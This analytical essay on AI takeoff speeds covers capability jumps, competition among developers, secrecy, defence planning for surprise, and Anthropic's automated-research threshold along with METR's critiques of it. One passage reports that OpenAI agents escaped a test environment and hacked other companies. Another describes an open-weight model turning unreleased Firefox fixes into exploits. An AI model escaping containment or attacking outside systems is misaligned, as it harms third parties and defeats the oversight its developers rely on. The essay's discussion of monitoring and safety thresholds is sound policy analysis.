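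ARC-AGI-3 had no earlier trend to break, so AI Impacts would not count it as a jump. The results surprised many people and show very fast progress, but they don't establish a jump. Mathematics also had intermediate steps. Bengio and colleagues report that the best score on FrontierMath had already risen from about 10 to 25 percent during 2025.

Open problems in mathematics, by contrast, have a record going back decades, because mathematicians were working on them long before AI. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a LessWrong analysis by djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months before December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for one year was four. The solutions came during a wave of AI results that included the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

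At the earlier pace, those 32 solutions would have taken more than 34 years. They took six months, so the jump is more than 33 years, well past AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial one. It is the clearest jump in AI progress so far, and it occurred in something people had been trying hard to improve. AI Impacts had said that a case like this would make it consider further jumps more likely.

AI's achievements jumped, but its underlying ability may have risen much more smoothly. Rodriguez reports that, according to METR, improvement in AI's scores on mathematics tests has not sped up much, even while AI was solving famous problems. The transatlantic speed record jumped in 1919 for a similar reason. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. After it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began to arrive one after another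 in a single Slack thread, according to Free Press Journal. People who followed the test scores had reason to expect that AI would eventually solve such problems, but they could not have predicted from the scores when it would, or that it would solve so many close together.

This supports one of the jump view's claims, that an ordinary improvement can have an abrupt effect when it passes a critical point. It doesn't support the idea that the critical point must come without warning, or that passing it in one field means passing it in all of them.

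### Google DeepMind's steady index and records of real work

Google DeepMind's internal data show no comparable break. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speedup in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

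AI may have contributed substantially even though the index held steady, because new ideas get harder to find and AI may have supplied the extra research effort needed to maintain the pace. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. That is hard to reconcile with the October report unless AI's help had grown quickly in the meantime or had mainly kept progress from slowing. Either way, the index is good evidence that heavy use of AI in programming doesn't automatically double the pace of research, and that Anthropic's figures don't represent the whole industry.

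Naam compares benchmark forecasts with the work that employees actually give to AI. At an 80 percent success rate, models inside Google could complete tasks of around nine minutes, and those inside OpenAI could complete tasks of around 16 minutes. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The corresponding time horizons estimated from ECI scores are roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

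Some gap between benchmark results and real work was predictable, because METR bases its task lengths on generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the code can be up to ten times as fast. Benchmark tasks are also self-contained and have clear answers, whereas real work often depends on other people's work and on goals nobody has written down. But the gap in Naam's figures is well over tenfold, which is a strong objection to treating a benchmark horizon of several hours as a measure of what AI can do unaided in an office.

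They are weaker evidence on whether progress has jumped. A constant 33-fold discount would lower the whole curve without changing its shape, and at one doubling every four months, AI would make up the difference in about 20 months. The slower growth that Naam found at OpenAI between June and October is more direct evidence, but it covers only four months at one company. Employees may also hand over harder tasks as models improve, which would hold down the success rate even if ability rose. Naam could not run the same comparison for Anthropic, where METR found the speedup, because Anthropic has not published such data.

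## How development by many organisations changes the comparison

The Manhattan Project had one owner, whereas several competing companies build frontier AI. METR's finding about Anthropic may not hold for the others. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimate of the speedup falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes every developer's models. The industry may therefore have accelerated much less than Anthropic.

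Distributed development could make sudden jumps more or less common, or harder to see. "Distributed" can mean that several organisations each build a powerful system, or that many weaker systems can together do something none of them can do alone. Most arguments about competition concern rival developers, so they are little help in understanding groups of systems.

### How rivals fill in the steps

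In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson made the classic case that having many developers keeps progress smooth. He argued that innovation comes mostly in small pieces, which different people find and then copy, sell and combine. A team with one brilliant idea would still need thousands of other people's ideas, and its rivals would soon use the brilliant one too. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* adds that powerful AI is more likely to be widespread if AI systems can easily trade knowledge and pieces of code. Today a company can copy a published method or hire its inventor, but it can't extract one skill from a rival's trained model and add it to its own.

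Rivals also smooth the public record of AI progress by releasing models at different times. If one company improves steadily but releases a model only once a year, the record rises in steps of a year's progress. With five such companies releasing at evenly spaced dates, each step is only 2.4 months of progress. But if one of them finds a method worth three years of progress, the record still jumps by about three years when that company releases a model using it, because staggered releases don't split a large discovery into smaller ones.

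In spring 2026, the leading American companies were close enough in capability that one company's models could fill the gaps between another's releases. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro 159 points on the ECI, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155. Frontier scores had been rising by about 15 points a year, so the four-point range represents three to four months of progress. The margins of error are wider than the gaps between the scores, and the comparison excludes the unreleased Mythos.

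### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates of the lag. Government testers, including the American centre CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), have made their own. CAISI compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 with American models in five fields, and AISI tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks.

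| Source | Date | What it compared with the frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open-weight models, general ability | about 3 months |
| CAISI | spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4, general ability | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight models, general ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight models, cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open-weight models, cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

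The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the lag AISI measured between open-weight and frontier models was previously six to ten months.

The choice of test explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months where the questions are public, but eight to ten where they are private. One likely reason is that developers can tune their models to questions they have seen, so the private tests probably give the better estimate. The method of converting scores into time also matters. Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag corresponds to a gap of 8 ECI points. Epoch AI compares that gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

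The Chinese company Moonshot surprised American officials in this way when it presented Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), the officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Kimi K3 then ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on a general leaderboard of text models, and cost 40 percent less. A follower that overtakes a recent leader can upset a plan even if it does not advance the frontier. In October, however, Epoch AI still measured a lag of at least six months in cyber ability.

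AISI values the lag because it gives defenders time to prepare. Those with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. They must act before the followers catch up completely, because a model can be dangerous while it is still behind. In October Epoch AI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could take Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users and turn them into working attacks. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

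The same lag also means a larger capability gap once the leader speeds up. Suppose a follower always reaches the leader's level six months late. If the leader moves twice as fast, it makes a year's worth of progress at the old rate in those six months, so defenders have twice as much to prepare for in the same time.

The gap grows further if the follower can't speed up as well. After a year, the leader has made two years of progress at the old rate and the follower has made one, so a gap of half a year's progress has grown to a year and a half. But the follower is only nine months behind, because that is how long the leader took to make its last year and a half of progress. A government that tracked only the lag in months would see it rise by half, from six months to nine, while the gap in ability tripled.

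### More developers, more attempts

Competition might also make jumps likelier, because each developer is another chance for one to happen. If n developers each have an independent chance p of producing a jump in a given year, then:

chance of at least one jump = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If ten developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of a sudden jump, the chance that at least one of them jumps is about 18 percent. But developers who read the same papers, buy the same chips and hire from one another are far from independent. If either all ten jump or none does, the chance is still 2 percent. In the middle row below, about half of each developer's chance comes from a cause that affects all ten together.

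| How the ten chances are related | Over one year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 18% | 64% |
| About half from a shared cause | 10% | 42% |
| Perfectly correlated | 2% | 10% |

The calculation assumes that each new developer brings its own money and talent. If ten companies split what one programme would have had, each might have a chance of only 0.2 percent, and the total is back to 2 percent even if they are independent. More effort or more variety raises the odds, but neither requires competition, since a central programme could also fund ten teams with different ideas.

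Competition may make ordinary progress steadier while making rare, large discoveries more likely. Suppose ten developers start level and each gains one year of progress a year on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 years. If their results are independent and follow a bell curve, the best of the ten gains about 1.46 years on average, with a standard deviation of 0.18. The frontier therefore moves faster and more steadily than any single developer would on average. Under a bell curve, a developer would almost never gain five years at once. But if such discoveries are possible, having ten developers makes it more likely that somebody finds one.

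This makes Hanson's argument strong for the routine improvements that make up most of AI's history, but weak against the single undiscovered method that Byrnes expects. When companies copy one another quickly, they have fewer independent chances of a jump, and the first to make one loses its advantage sooner.

April 2026 provides a small test. AISI found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in cyber ability since its testing began. The companies announced them 16 days apart, which suggests that the gains had shared causes and that neither company was alone at this level for long. Competition shortened one company's lead in this case, but defenders still had to cope with a sudden gain, now in two companies' models.

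The number of developers today doesn't show how many will matter after a jump. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* assumes that one project would probably reach a discontinuity first and begin as the only leader. Even without a jump, high fixed costs could leave only a few projects at the frontier. A planner would be reasoning in a circle if they argued that AI can't jump because many companies are building it, and that many companies will share powerful AI because it can't jump.

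### What secrecy hides

Most companies release only some of the models they build, so insiders and outsiders can see progress differently. Suppose a company is moving at twice its old pace and finishes an internal model every two months, so each model represents four months of progress at the old pace. If the company releases every third model, its staff see three equal steps, but the public sees a year of progress arrive at once after six months. Outsiders who expected the old trend see a jump of six months beyond it. Anthropic's three unreleased models from July to October 2026 put outsiders in roughly this position.

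Secrecy can also hide a real jump. A company that gains three years of progress in one training run could release weaker versions over the following months, so that its public progress looks smooth. Even when a company has released a model, outsiders can't reproduce everything the company does with it. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, estimates that companies devote something like 10,000 times as much computing to their own use of AI as ordinary users have. The figure is a rough guess, but a model's abilities often depend on how much computing it can use, so companies can get more out of the same model than outsiders can.

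Anthropic's August risk report shows how much can differ between the public and private versions of one document. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. Readers of the public version would have known that the company's best guess was below two, but not how close to two it was.

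Competition is one reason for this secrecy, since Anthropic redacted METR's report partly to avoid speeding up its rivals. If the redacted pages would have helped them, publishing those pages would have made the frontier more crowded and better understood, but would also have sped up progress.

Wartime secrecy hid the existence of the atomic bomb project, but a single authority could see all of it. AI companies advertise their projects but hide the details from one another, so nobody has all of their internal records. Each company's staff can follow their own trend but may experience a rival's release as a jump. Outsiders have some access, since AISI and CAISI test models and METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, but it covers only particular models or one company. La Nación's *Qué tienen en común la IA y el proyecto Manhattan* therefore goes too far when it argues that any agency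 supervising these companies would depend on whatever information they chose to hand over, because nobody outside them can evaluate their models. Zvi Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic's records, which would bring one government closer to the overview that the Manhattan Project's leaders had.

### A general ability from many narrower systems

All of this assumes that some developer has the powerful system. In 2019 the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed a different picture, called comprehensive AI services. He expects advanced AI to resemble an economy of services, each built for a limited task such as translating a contract or designing a chip. Some services help develop new ones, so a research feedback loop can run without any single system improving itself. Together the services may reach superintelligent ability, although none is a general agent.

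Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that most safety methods assume AGI will arrive as one system, which its developer can test before release. They think AGI might instead first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that have complementary skills but are each below the level of AGI.

In one example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. The first agent takes the request and divides up the work. The second searches for news and company filings, the third extracts figures from those documents, and the fourth writes code to analyse the figures. The first agent then combines the results.

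A simple calculation shows how such a group could improve suddenly. Suppose a task has five steps, and each of five specialist agents succeeds 95 percent of the time at its own step but only 20 percent of the time at the others. The result depends almost entirely on who gets which step:

| How the agents divide the task | Chance of completing it |
|---|---|
| One specialist does everything | 0.15% |
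| Each step goes to a random specialist | 0.5% |
| The right specialist gets each step 80% of the time | 33% |
| The right specialist always gets the step | 77% |

A better orchestrator, the program that assigns the steps, could raise the success rate from almost nothing to 77 percent even if no specialist improved. Each developer could test its own agent the day before and the day after the orchestrator improved and find no change. Tomašev and colleagues think the transition could be sudden for this reason, or gradual if skills accumulate slowly. They think it could also happen without an orchestrator if agents can find and hire one another. People might supply some of the missing skills, such as by doing physical tasks, while the agents set the goals.

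How fast a network of AI agents grows would depend partly on how hard it is to connect them. The network stays sparse if every connection needs custom work, but common standards could make connecting agents so easy that the network grows faster than anyone builds safeguards for it. Two such standards, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, already exist, and some agents already direct others. Businesses also have a financial motive to use specialised agents, because they have little reason to pay for the best general model when a cheap specialist is good enough.

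So the parts exist, but the network is still hypothetical. The financial report is an illustration, and an orchestrated group at one company is much easier to test than a general system that emerges across many companies. Stronger single models also weaken the argument. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could not complete software tasks longer than three hours, but two months later METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. In the five-step example, a single model that succeeded 95 percent of the time at every step would do as well as the perfectly organised team, and its developer would detect that ability in testing. The patchwork would then mainly make the work cheaper.

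The proposal's most useful contribution is to monitoring. Tomašev and colleagues would track the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, how often new combinations produce new abilities, and whether stable clusters of closely connected agents are forming. They accept that there may be no clear moment of arrival, in which case monitoring would need to record how fast group ability is growing as well as whether it has passed a fixed threshold. No developer has the data to do this for agents it doesn't own, so Tomašev and colleagues also propose markets in which agents trade under supervision, cut off from the open internet and real financial systems until people have checked their outputs.

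### Who could stop

An American president could have ended the Manhattan Project by order, but nobody has that control over all the companies and countries that build frontier AI. The historian Adam Tooze makes this the main difference between the bomb project and AI development. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the bomb project would not have caused a stock market crash. His *Financial Times* column describes the Manhattan Project as a model of industrial policy run by state experts, whereas technology companies first paid for AI out of their own cash and now depend on Wall Street as well. The companies' leaders have conflicts of interest, so when they warn of danger and ask for a slower pace, people suspect them of wanting rules that protect their position.

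The contrast is fair for a single programme but less so for a race between states. The United States could have stopped its own project but not the Soviet one. La Nación describes the present situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer to stop together. The United States fears that China will win the race, and China sees American limits on chip exports as an attempt to keep it in second place. The American companies face the same dilemma among themselves. Merging them into one national programme would remove that dilemma but not the one between the two countries.

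A single authority can also ignore the people who want to stop. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 other scientists on the project asked Truman not to use the bomb on cities without warning. Their petition stalled in the chain of command, and the government kept it secret until 1961.

Their counterparts in 2026 could speak openly. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. It had 1,224 signatures by the time of Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that the signatories wanted the American government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*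 (2026) adds that they wanted this to be an international effort, with both technical and governance tools.

The heads of the companies made similar appeals. OpenAI had revealed in July that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause training and that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt. In September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it.

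La Nación dismisses these calls for a slowdown as corporate marketing. OpenAI's pause counts against that, since the company lost training time. But during the same months METR found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's leaders may sincerely want everyone to slow down but still be unwilling to go first.

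A company that paused alone would achieve little because its rivals would soon catch up. Based on ECI scores from spring 2026, if OpenAI had stopped at GPT-5.5 Pro, Google would have caught up in about two months at the usual pace, or one month at twice that pace. A longer pause would need an agreement among rivals and a way to check that they were keeping it. Model weights would be harder to monitor than missiles or plutonium, which nuclear inspectors can count and audit, because anyone who has the weights can copy them in minutes. Inspectors would have a better chance of monitoring the large data centres where companies train new models.

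## Choosing a baseline when either mistake is costly

Rivals would need time to agree on a pause and set up inspections, so governments and companies have to start preparing before they know how takeoff will go. They don't need to settle the dispute between the three views first, because people who disagree widely about the odds of a jump should often make the same preparations.

### When a preparation is worth its cost

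A preparation is worth making when:

probability × loss × share of the loss averted > cost

Suppose a planner sees a 5 percent chance of a capability jump that would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and a reserve team would avert 30 percent of that loss. The team is worth 0.05 × 1,000 × 0.3 = 15 units. The planner should pay for it if it costs 10 units but not if it costs 20.

Dividing the team's cost by the loss it would avert gives the lowest probability of a jump at which the team is worth having. If the team costs 10 units, that probability is 10 ÷ 300, or 3.3 percent. The team is therefore worth paying for whether one puts the chance of a jump at 4 percent or 40 percent.

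Making the jump the baseline is a different decision. Suppose that rebuilding the whole plan around it would cost 60 units and avert 70 percent of the loss:

| Probability of the jump | Net benefit of the reserve team | Net benefit of the rebuild | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −4 | −46 | Neither |
| 5% | 5 | −25 | Reserve team |
| 10% | 20 | 10 | Reserve team |
| 20% | 50 | 80 | Rebuild |
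| 50% | 140 | 290 | Rebuild |

The rebuild becomes a better choice than the reserve team when the chance of a jump exceeds 12.5 percent. Between 3.3 and 12.5 percent, the planner should prepare for a jump but keep a different baseline. Greenblatt's estimates for a jump worth at least two years of progress fall on both sides of 12.5 percent. He gives 10 percent before AI fully automates AI research and 20 percent before extremely capable superintelligence. The costs here are invented, so this doesn't settle what a real planner should do, but it shows that a modest disagreement about the odds can change the best choice near a threshold and make no difference elsewhere.

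The share of the loss that a measure averts may be the least certain figure, though people argue mostly about the probability and the loss. If the reserve team would avert 3 percent of the loss instead of 30, it is worth only 1.5 units. Nobody has tried any safety measure against a real takeoff, so these shares are guesses. Measures also overlap, so a second team that averts 30 percent of the remaining loss is worth 10.5 units, not another 15.

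### What each wrong baseline costs

A planner can be wrong in six ways:

| Baseline | What happens instead | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual progress | A jump | Safeguards are unfinished and there is no time to react |
| Gradual progress | Rapid but continuous progress | Warnings arrive, but laws and safety reviews move too slowly to use them |
| Rapid but continuous progress | Gradual progress | Money and public trust run out too early |
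| Rapid but continuous progress | A jump | Emergency measures wait for a signal that never comes |
| A jump | Gradual progress | Safeguards suit a system nobody builds, and planners learn too little from weaker AI |
| A jump | Rapid but continuous progress | Planners neglect warnings they could have used |

Postponing some defences, as DeepMind's plan allows, saves effort if progress is continuous but leaves a gap in protection if it isn't. Planners who prepare too early lose money but can usually change course, while those who prepare too late may not get a second chance. This is a reason to err towards preparing early, but only while planners still have enough money and trust to keep going.

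Suppose a yearly check detects 90 percent of jumps and wrongly reports one in 10 percent of the years without a jump. If the chance of a jump is 5 percent a year, 1,000 years of checks would produce, on average, 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. About two in three alarms would be false, even though the check is fairly accurate. Responding could still be worthwhile, but after several false alarms officials might ignore the next one. The American system for detecting nuclear tests kept operating through 111 false alerts partly because the first response took little effort, since analysts only had to examine a filter.

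A baseline can also affect what happens. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts of early AGI attract money and talent, which may bring it closer, while forecasts of a long wait may encourage complacency. They cite as a precedent Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular pace. The semiconductor industry adopted it as a shared timetable, and companies that fell behind it expected to lose. A government that publicly plans around a sudden takeoff could similarly persuade its rivals to race.

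### How defence planners classified surprise

Military planners have faced a version of this choice for decades. The Defense Science Board (2009), which advises the American defence secretary, published a study of "capability surprise", meaning an ability that an adversary unexpectedly acquires or uses. The study divided these surprises into two groups.

"Known" surprises are those that the country should have seen coming but did not prepare for, because preparing was difficult, expensive or unwelcome. The board named attacks on computer networks, attacks in space and nuclear attacks. "Surprising" surprises are those that someone might have anticipated, but only as one of hundreds or thousands of possibilities, too many to prepare for. In both cases, the board thought the main failure was that officials had no systematic way to decide which possibilities to act on and how much to do about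 each, rather than a lack of imagination.

Under this classification, a rapid research feedback loop is now a known surprise, because the evidence for it is public and its effects could be catastrophic. An undiscovered learning method of the kind Byrnes expects is closer to the other group. The board proposed exercises, regular assessments and measurable goals with deadlines for known surprises. For the other group, it proposed a warning office that would sift the possibilities and bring a few to senior leaders, with options for responding.

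It also called for routine use of red teams, groups that attack a plan as an opponent would, throughout the defence department, and for a permanent office to get new equipment into use quickly. The warning office would find a problem, the red teams would show how badly existing plans handled it, and the equipment office would supply the equipment needed to fix it.

According to the supporting papers in *Report of the Defense Science Board 2008 Summer Study on Capability Surprise* (John and Stein, 2010), surprise more often comes from an adversary using familiar technology in a new way, or fielding an expected technology unexpectedly early, and rarely from the existence of a new technology. American planners tended to assume that adversaries would field technology as slowly as the US procurement system did. The CIA had made a similar mistake in 1949, when it used the Manhattan Project as a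 timetable for the Soviet bomb.

The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a study for the US Army, uses four types of surprise from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Each has a rough counterpart in AI:

| Type of surprise | Military example | Closest case in AI |
|---|---|---|
| A major scientific or engineering breakthrough | American stealth aircraft | The learning method that Byrnes expects |
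| Secret progress that comes to light | Britain's breaking of the Enigma cipher | Anthropic's three unreleased models of July to October 2026 |
| Faster progress than expected | British radar in the Battle of Britain | The doubling of Anthropic's pace |
| A new use for existing technology | German tank tactics in 1940 | An orchestrator that combines ordinary agents |

The National Academies committee calls breakthroughs rare, and even its example, stealth aircraft, took years to develop. The United States began its secret programme in the 1970s, and the aircraft played a decisive role in the Gulf War of 1991. The underlying theory came from a Soviet physicist, so the Soviet Union lacked knowledge of the American programme more than the science.

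The committee compares early signals to a smoke alarm, which gives people time to act before the full force of a surprise arrives. Most of the four types build up over time, so early signals could reveal them, but a true jump may come without warning.

One of the committee's cases shows the risk of avoiding dangerous knowledge. During the Second World War, Germany tested metal strips that confused radar, then abandoned the work for fear that Britain would learn of it. Britain developed the same idea anyway and used it against German defences. By analogy, an AI company that refuses to test for a dangerous ability won't be ready when a rival's model has it. The military historian Michael Handel drew the broader lesson that staying a step ahead is safer than delaying development, but that reasoning can also justify a race.

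### Regret as a guide

In a later study, the Defense Science Board (2019) asked what the United States would regret neglecting by 2028. It chose ten areas, including defence against missiles, insiders and autonomous systems, and the resilience of the electricity grid.

Regret is useful for finding neglected dangers but a poor guide to how much to spend on them. Decision theorists measure it as the difference between the result of a choice and the best result available in the same circumstances. In the example of the reserve team and the rebuild, a jump would bring total losses of 710 units with the team and 360 with the rebuild, so the regret from choosing the team would be 350. If no jump came, the regret from choosing the rebuild would be only the 60 units it cost. A planner who minimised the largest possible regret would therefore rebuild even if the chance of a jump were one in a million.

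The board also concluded that credible deterrence almost always costs less than defence. That conclusion applies to only part of the AI problem. A threat of retaliation might discourage a government from stealing model weights or breaking an agreement to pause, but it can't prevent a training run from producing an unexpectedly capable model.

### How well these measures have worked

The evidence that such measures work is thin. John and Stein cite Cold War nuclear deterrence as perhaps the most compelling success, because the country paid for insurance against an existential danger without waiting for it to appear. No nuclear war followed, but one case can't show how much of that was due to deterrence and how much to luck. The 2008 study also compared the defence department with organisations that seemed to manage surprise well. The comparison is a good source of ideas, but organisations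 that managed surprise badly may have used the same methods.

The board observed that after almost every surprise, investigators find a warning that nobody heeded. They could probably also find warnings of many things that never happened. An unheeded warning is evidence of bad planning only if officials could have told it apart from the false ones at the time.

A decade after the 2008 study, the board was still complaining that agencies coordinated too slowly to keep up with new technology and that sunk costs, bureaucracy and tradition were delaying new equipment. This suggests that identifying the problem had not been enough to solve it, though it doesn't prove that the board's earlier proposals failed. The detection of the first Soviet nuclear test is stronger evidence, because the detection system worked years before analysts expected to need it. But its operators, unlike AI monitors,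 knew exactly what to look for.

### Anthropic's threshold

AI companies have tried to define in advance what would make them change course. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July contains a threshold for automated research. Anthropic would reach it if AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the company observed or expected a "dramatic acceleration", defined as two years of progress in one.

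In Anthropic's example of doubling, companies in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Twice the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a gain of about 81 times (9 × 9). Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration. Anthropic compares the new pace with the fastest progress it had sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

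The definition suits the rapid but continuous view because it measures speed. It would work less well for a jump, because one extraordinary model might cause harm before anyone calculated the new rate of progress.

Once the threshold is passed, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' motives and behaviour, and risk reports that outsiders review. It recommends much stricter protection across the industry, including security that could withstand the best-resourced attackers, but says it can't commit to this unilaterally.

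Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that if one careful company stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, judges it better to admit such limits than to retain promises the company would break. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new risk reports still depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose.

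Thresholds can work partly by setting a deadline for a company's own staff. Anthropic says its earlier thresholds made the importance of safeguards clear across a growing organisation and sped up work on them. This benefit is plausible, but the only evidence for it is the company's own account.

### METR's criticism of the February risk report

The threshold is only as useful as the company's evidence about whether a model has crossed it. In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined how Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind. The model had already mastered most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

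The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50 percent. That is too vague for the decision rule. If a measure would avert 30 percent of a 1,000-unit loss, a 1 percent chance justifies spending up to 3 units and a 40 percent chance justifies up to 120, but both count as "unlikely".

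Five employees gave a different answer at first. Anthropic then contacted them and reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold, although one had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but worried that following up only the alarming answers could bias the result. Employees could also see from the survey's title and introduction that the company would use it to rule the threshold in or out.

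METR's most important criticism was that Anthropic had treated evidence against full automation as enough to consider the risk low. Progress might accelerate enormously without full automation, because AI could write all the code, run every experiment and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. In the feedback-loop view, the first warnings should appear in this period before full automation, so a report that leaves it out misses the most useful ones.

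METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report, such as METR's own tests and months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It recommended larger surveys, an answer option for probabilities below 1 percent, and earlier indicators such as algorithmic efficiency and research spending.

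### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

By August, Anthropic was reporting on acceleration directly, and the argument shifted to whether its speedup was above or below twofold. METR's figure was 1.97, which over a year differs from two by only 11 days of progress at the old rate. According to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public report's "less than two".

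METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, though it found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Cotra read the findings of METR's November study as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Ord's estimate of a 1.4-fold speedup would put the company well short of the threshold.

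Anthropic's own position changed within days. The papers it filed for its planned share sale show the shift:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic told investors or the public |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had happened |
| 2 November | It had already failed to recognise one in time, and might soon meet the threshold |
| 9 November | Its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though this was uncertain |
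| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall pace |

The last two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Zinner defends using expectations because benchmark scores reflect faster research only after it has happened. But outsiders can't check a forecast whose evidence Anthropic has redacted. The company has said only that it is evaluating the implications, not which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects. Rodriguez wants it to carry out the security and monitoring measures it promised for this point.

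A precise line is a poor trigger for a quantity that nobody can measure precisely. METR's range for the speedup ran from 1.3 to 3. Instead of waiting for proof, a company could compare the two possible errors and act when:

probability that it has crossed the line > F ÷ (F + M)

Let F be the loss from acting when the line has not been crossed, and M the loss from failing to act when it has. Acting is justified once the probability of a crossing reaches F/(F + M), which is 10 percent if F is 10 units and M is 90. Under that rule, METR's judgement that a crossing by mid-July was plausible would probably have been enough to start the planned measures, even though most of the researchers thought no crossing had happened.

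A threshold for the general pace of research can also miss a surprise in one field, such as Mythos Preview's effect on computer security. Mowshowitz found it odd that Anthropic's August risk report left cyberattacks out of its main dangers, though he understood the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own.

### Testing intervals, pauses and halts

Anthropic's policy requires a risk report every three to six months. If the company decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research or misaligned behaviour than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. These intervals allow more progress as research speeds up:

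| Interval | Progress at twice the old pace | Progress at ten times the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2 months | 10 months |
| 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |

A report can also describe the situation as it was up to 30 days before publication, so a change just after that date could go unreported for about seven months, until the next regular report. The 30-day rule is much faster, but the 30 days start only when the company reaches its judgement, and the model may already be in use inside the company by then.

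Outside reviews take even longer. METR began reviewing the February report on 6 March and sent Anthropic the final versions on 27 April. In between, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. METR published its verdict on the mid-July models on 5 November, almost four months later. If progress were twice as fast as before, that delay would equal more than seven months of progress at the old pace.

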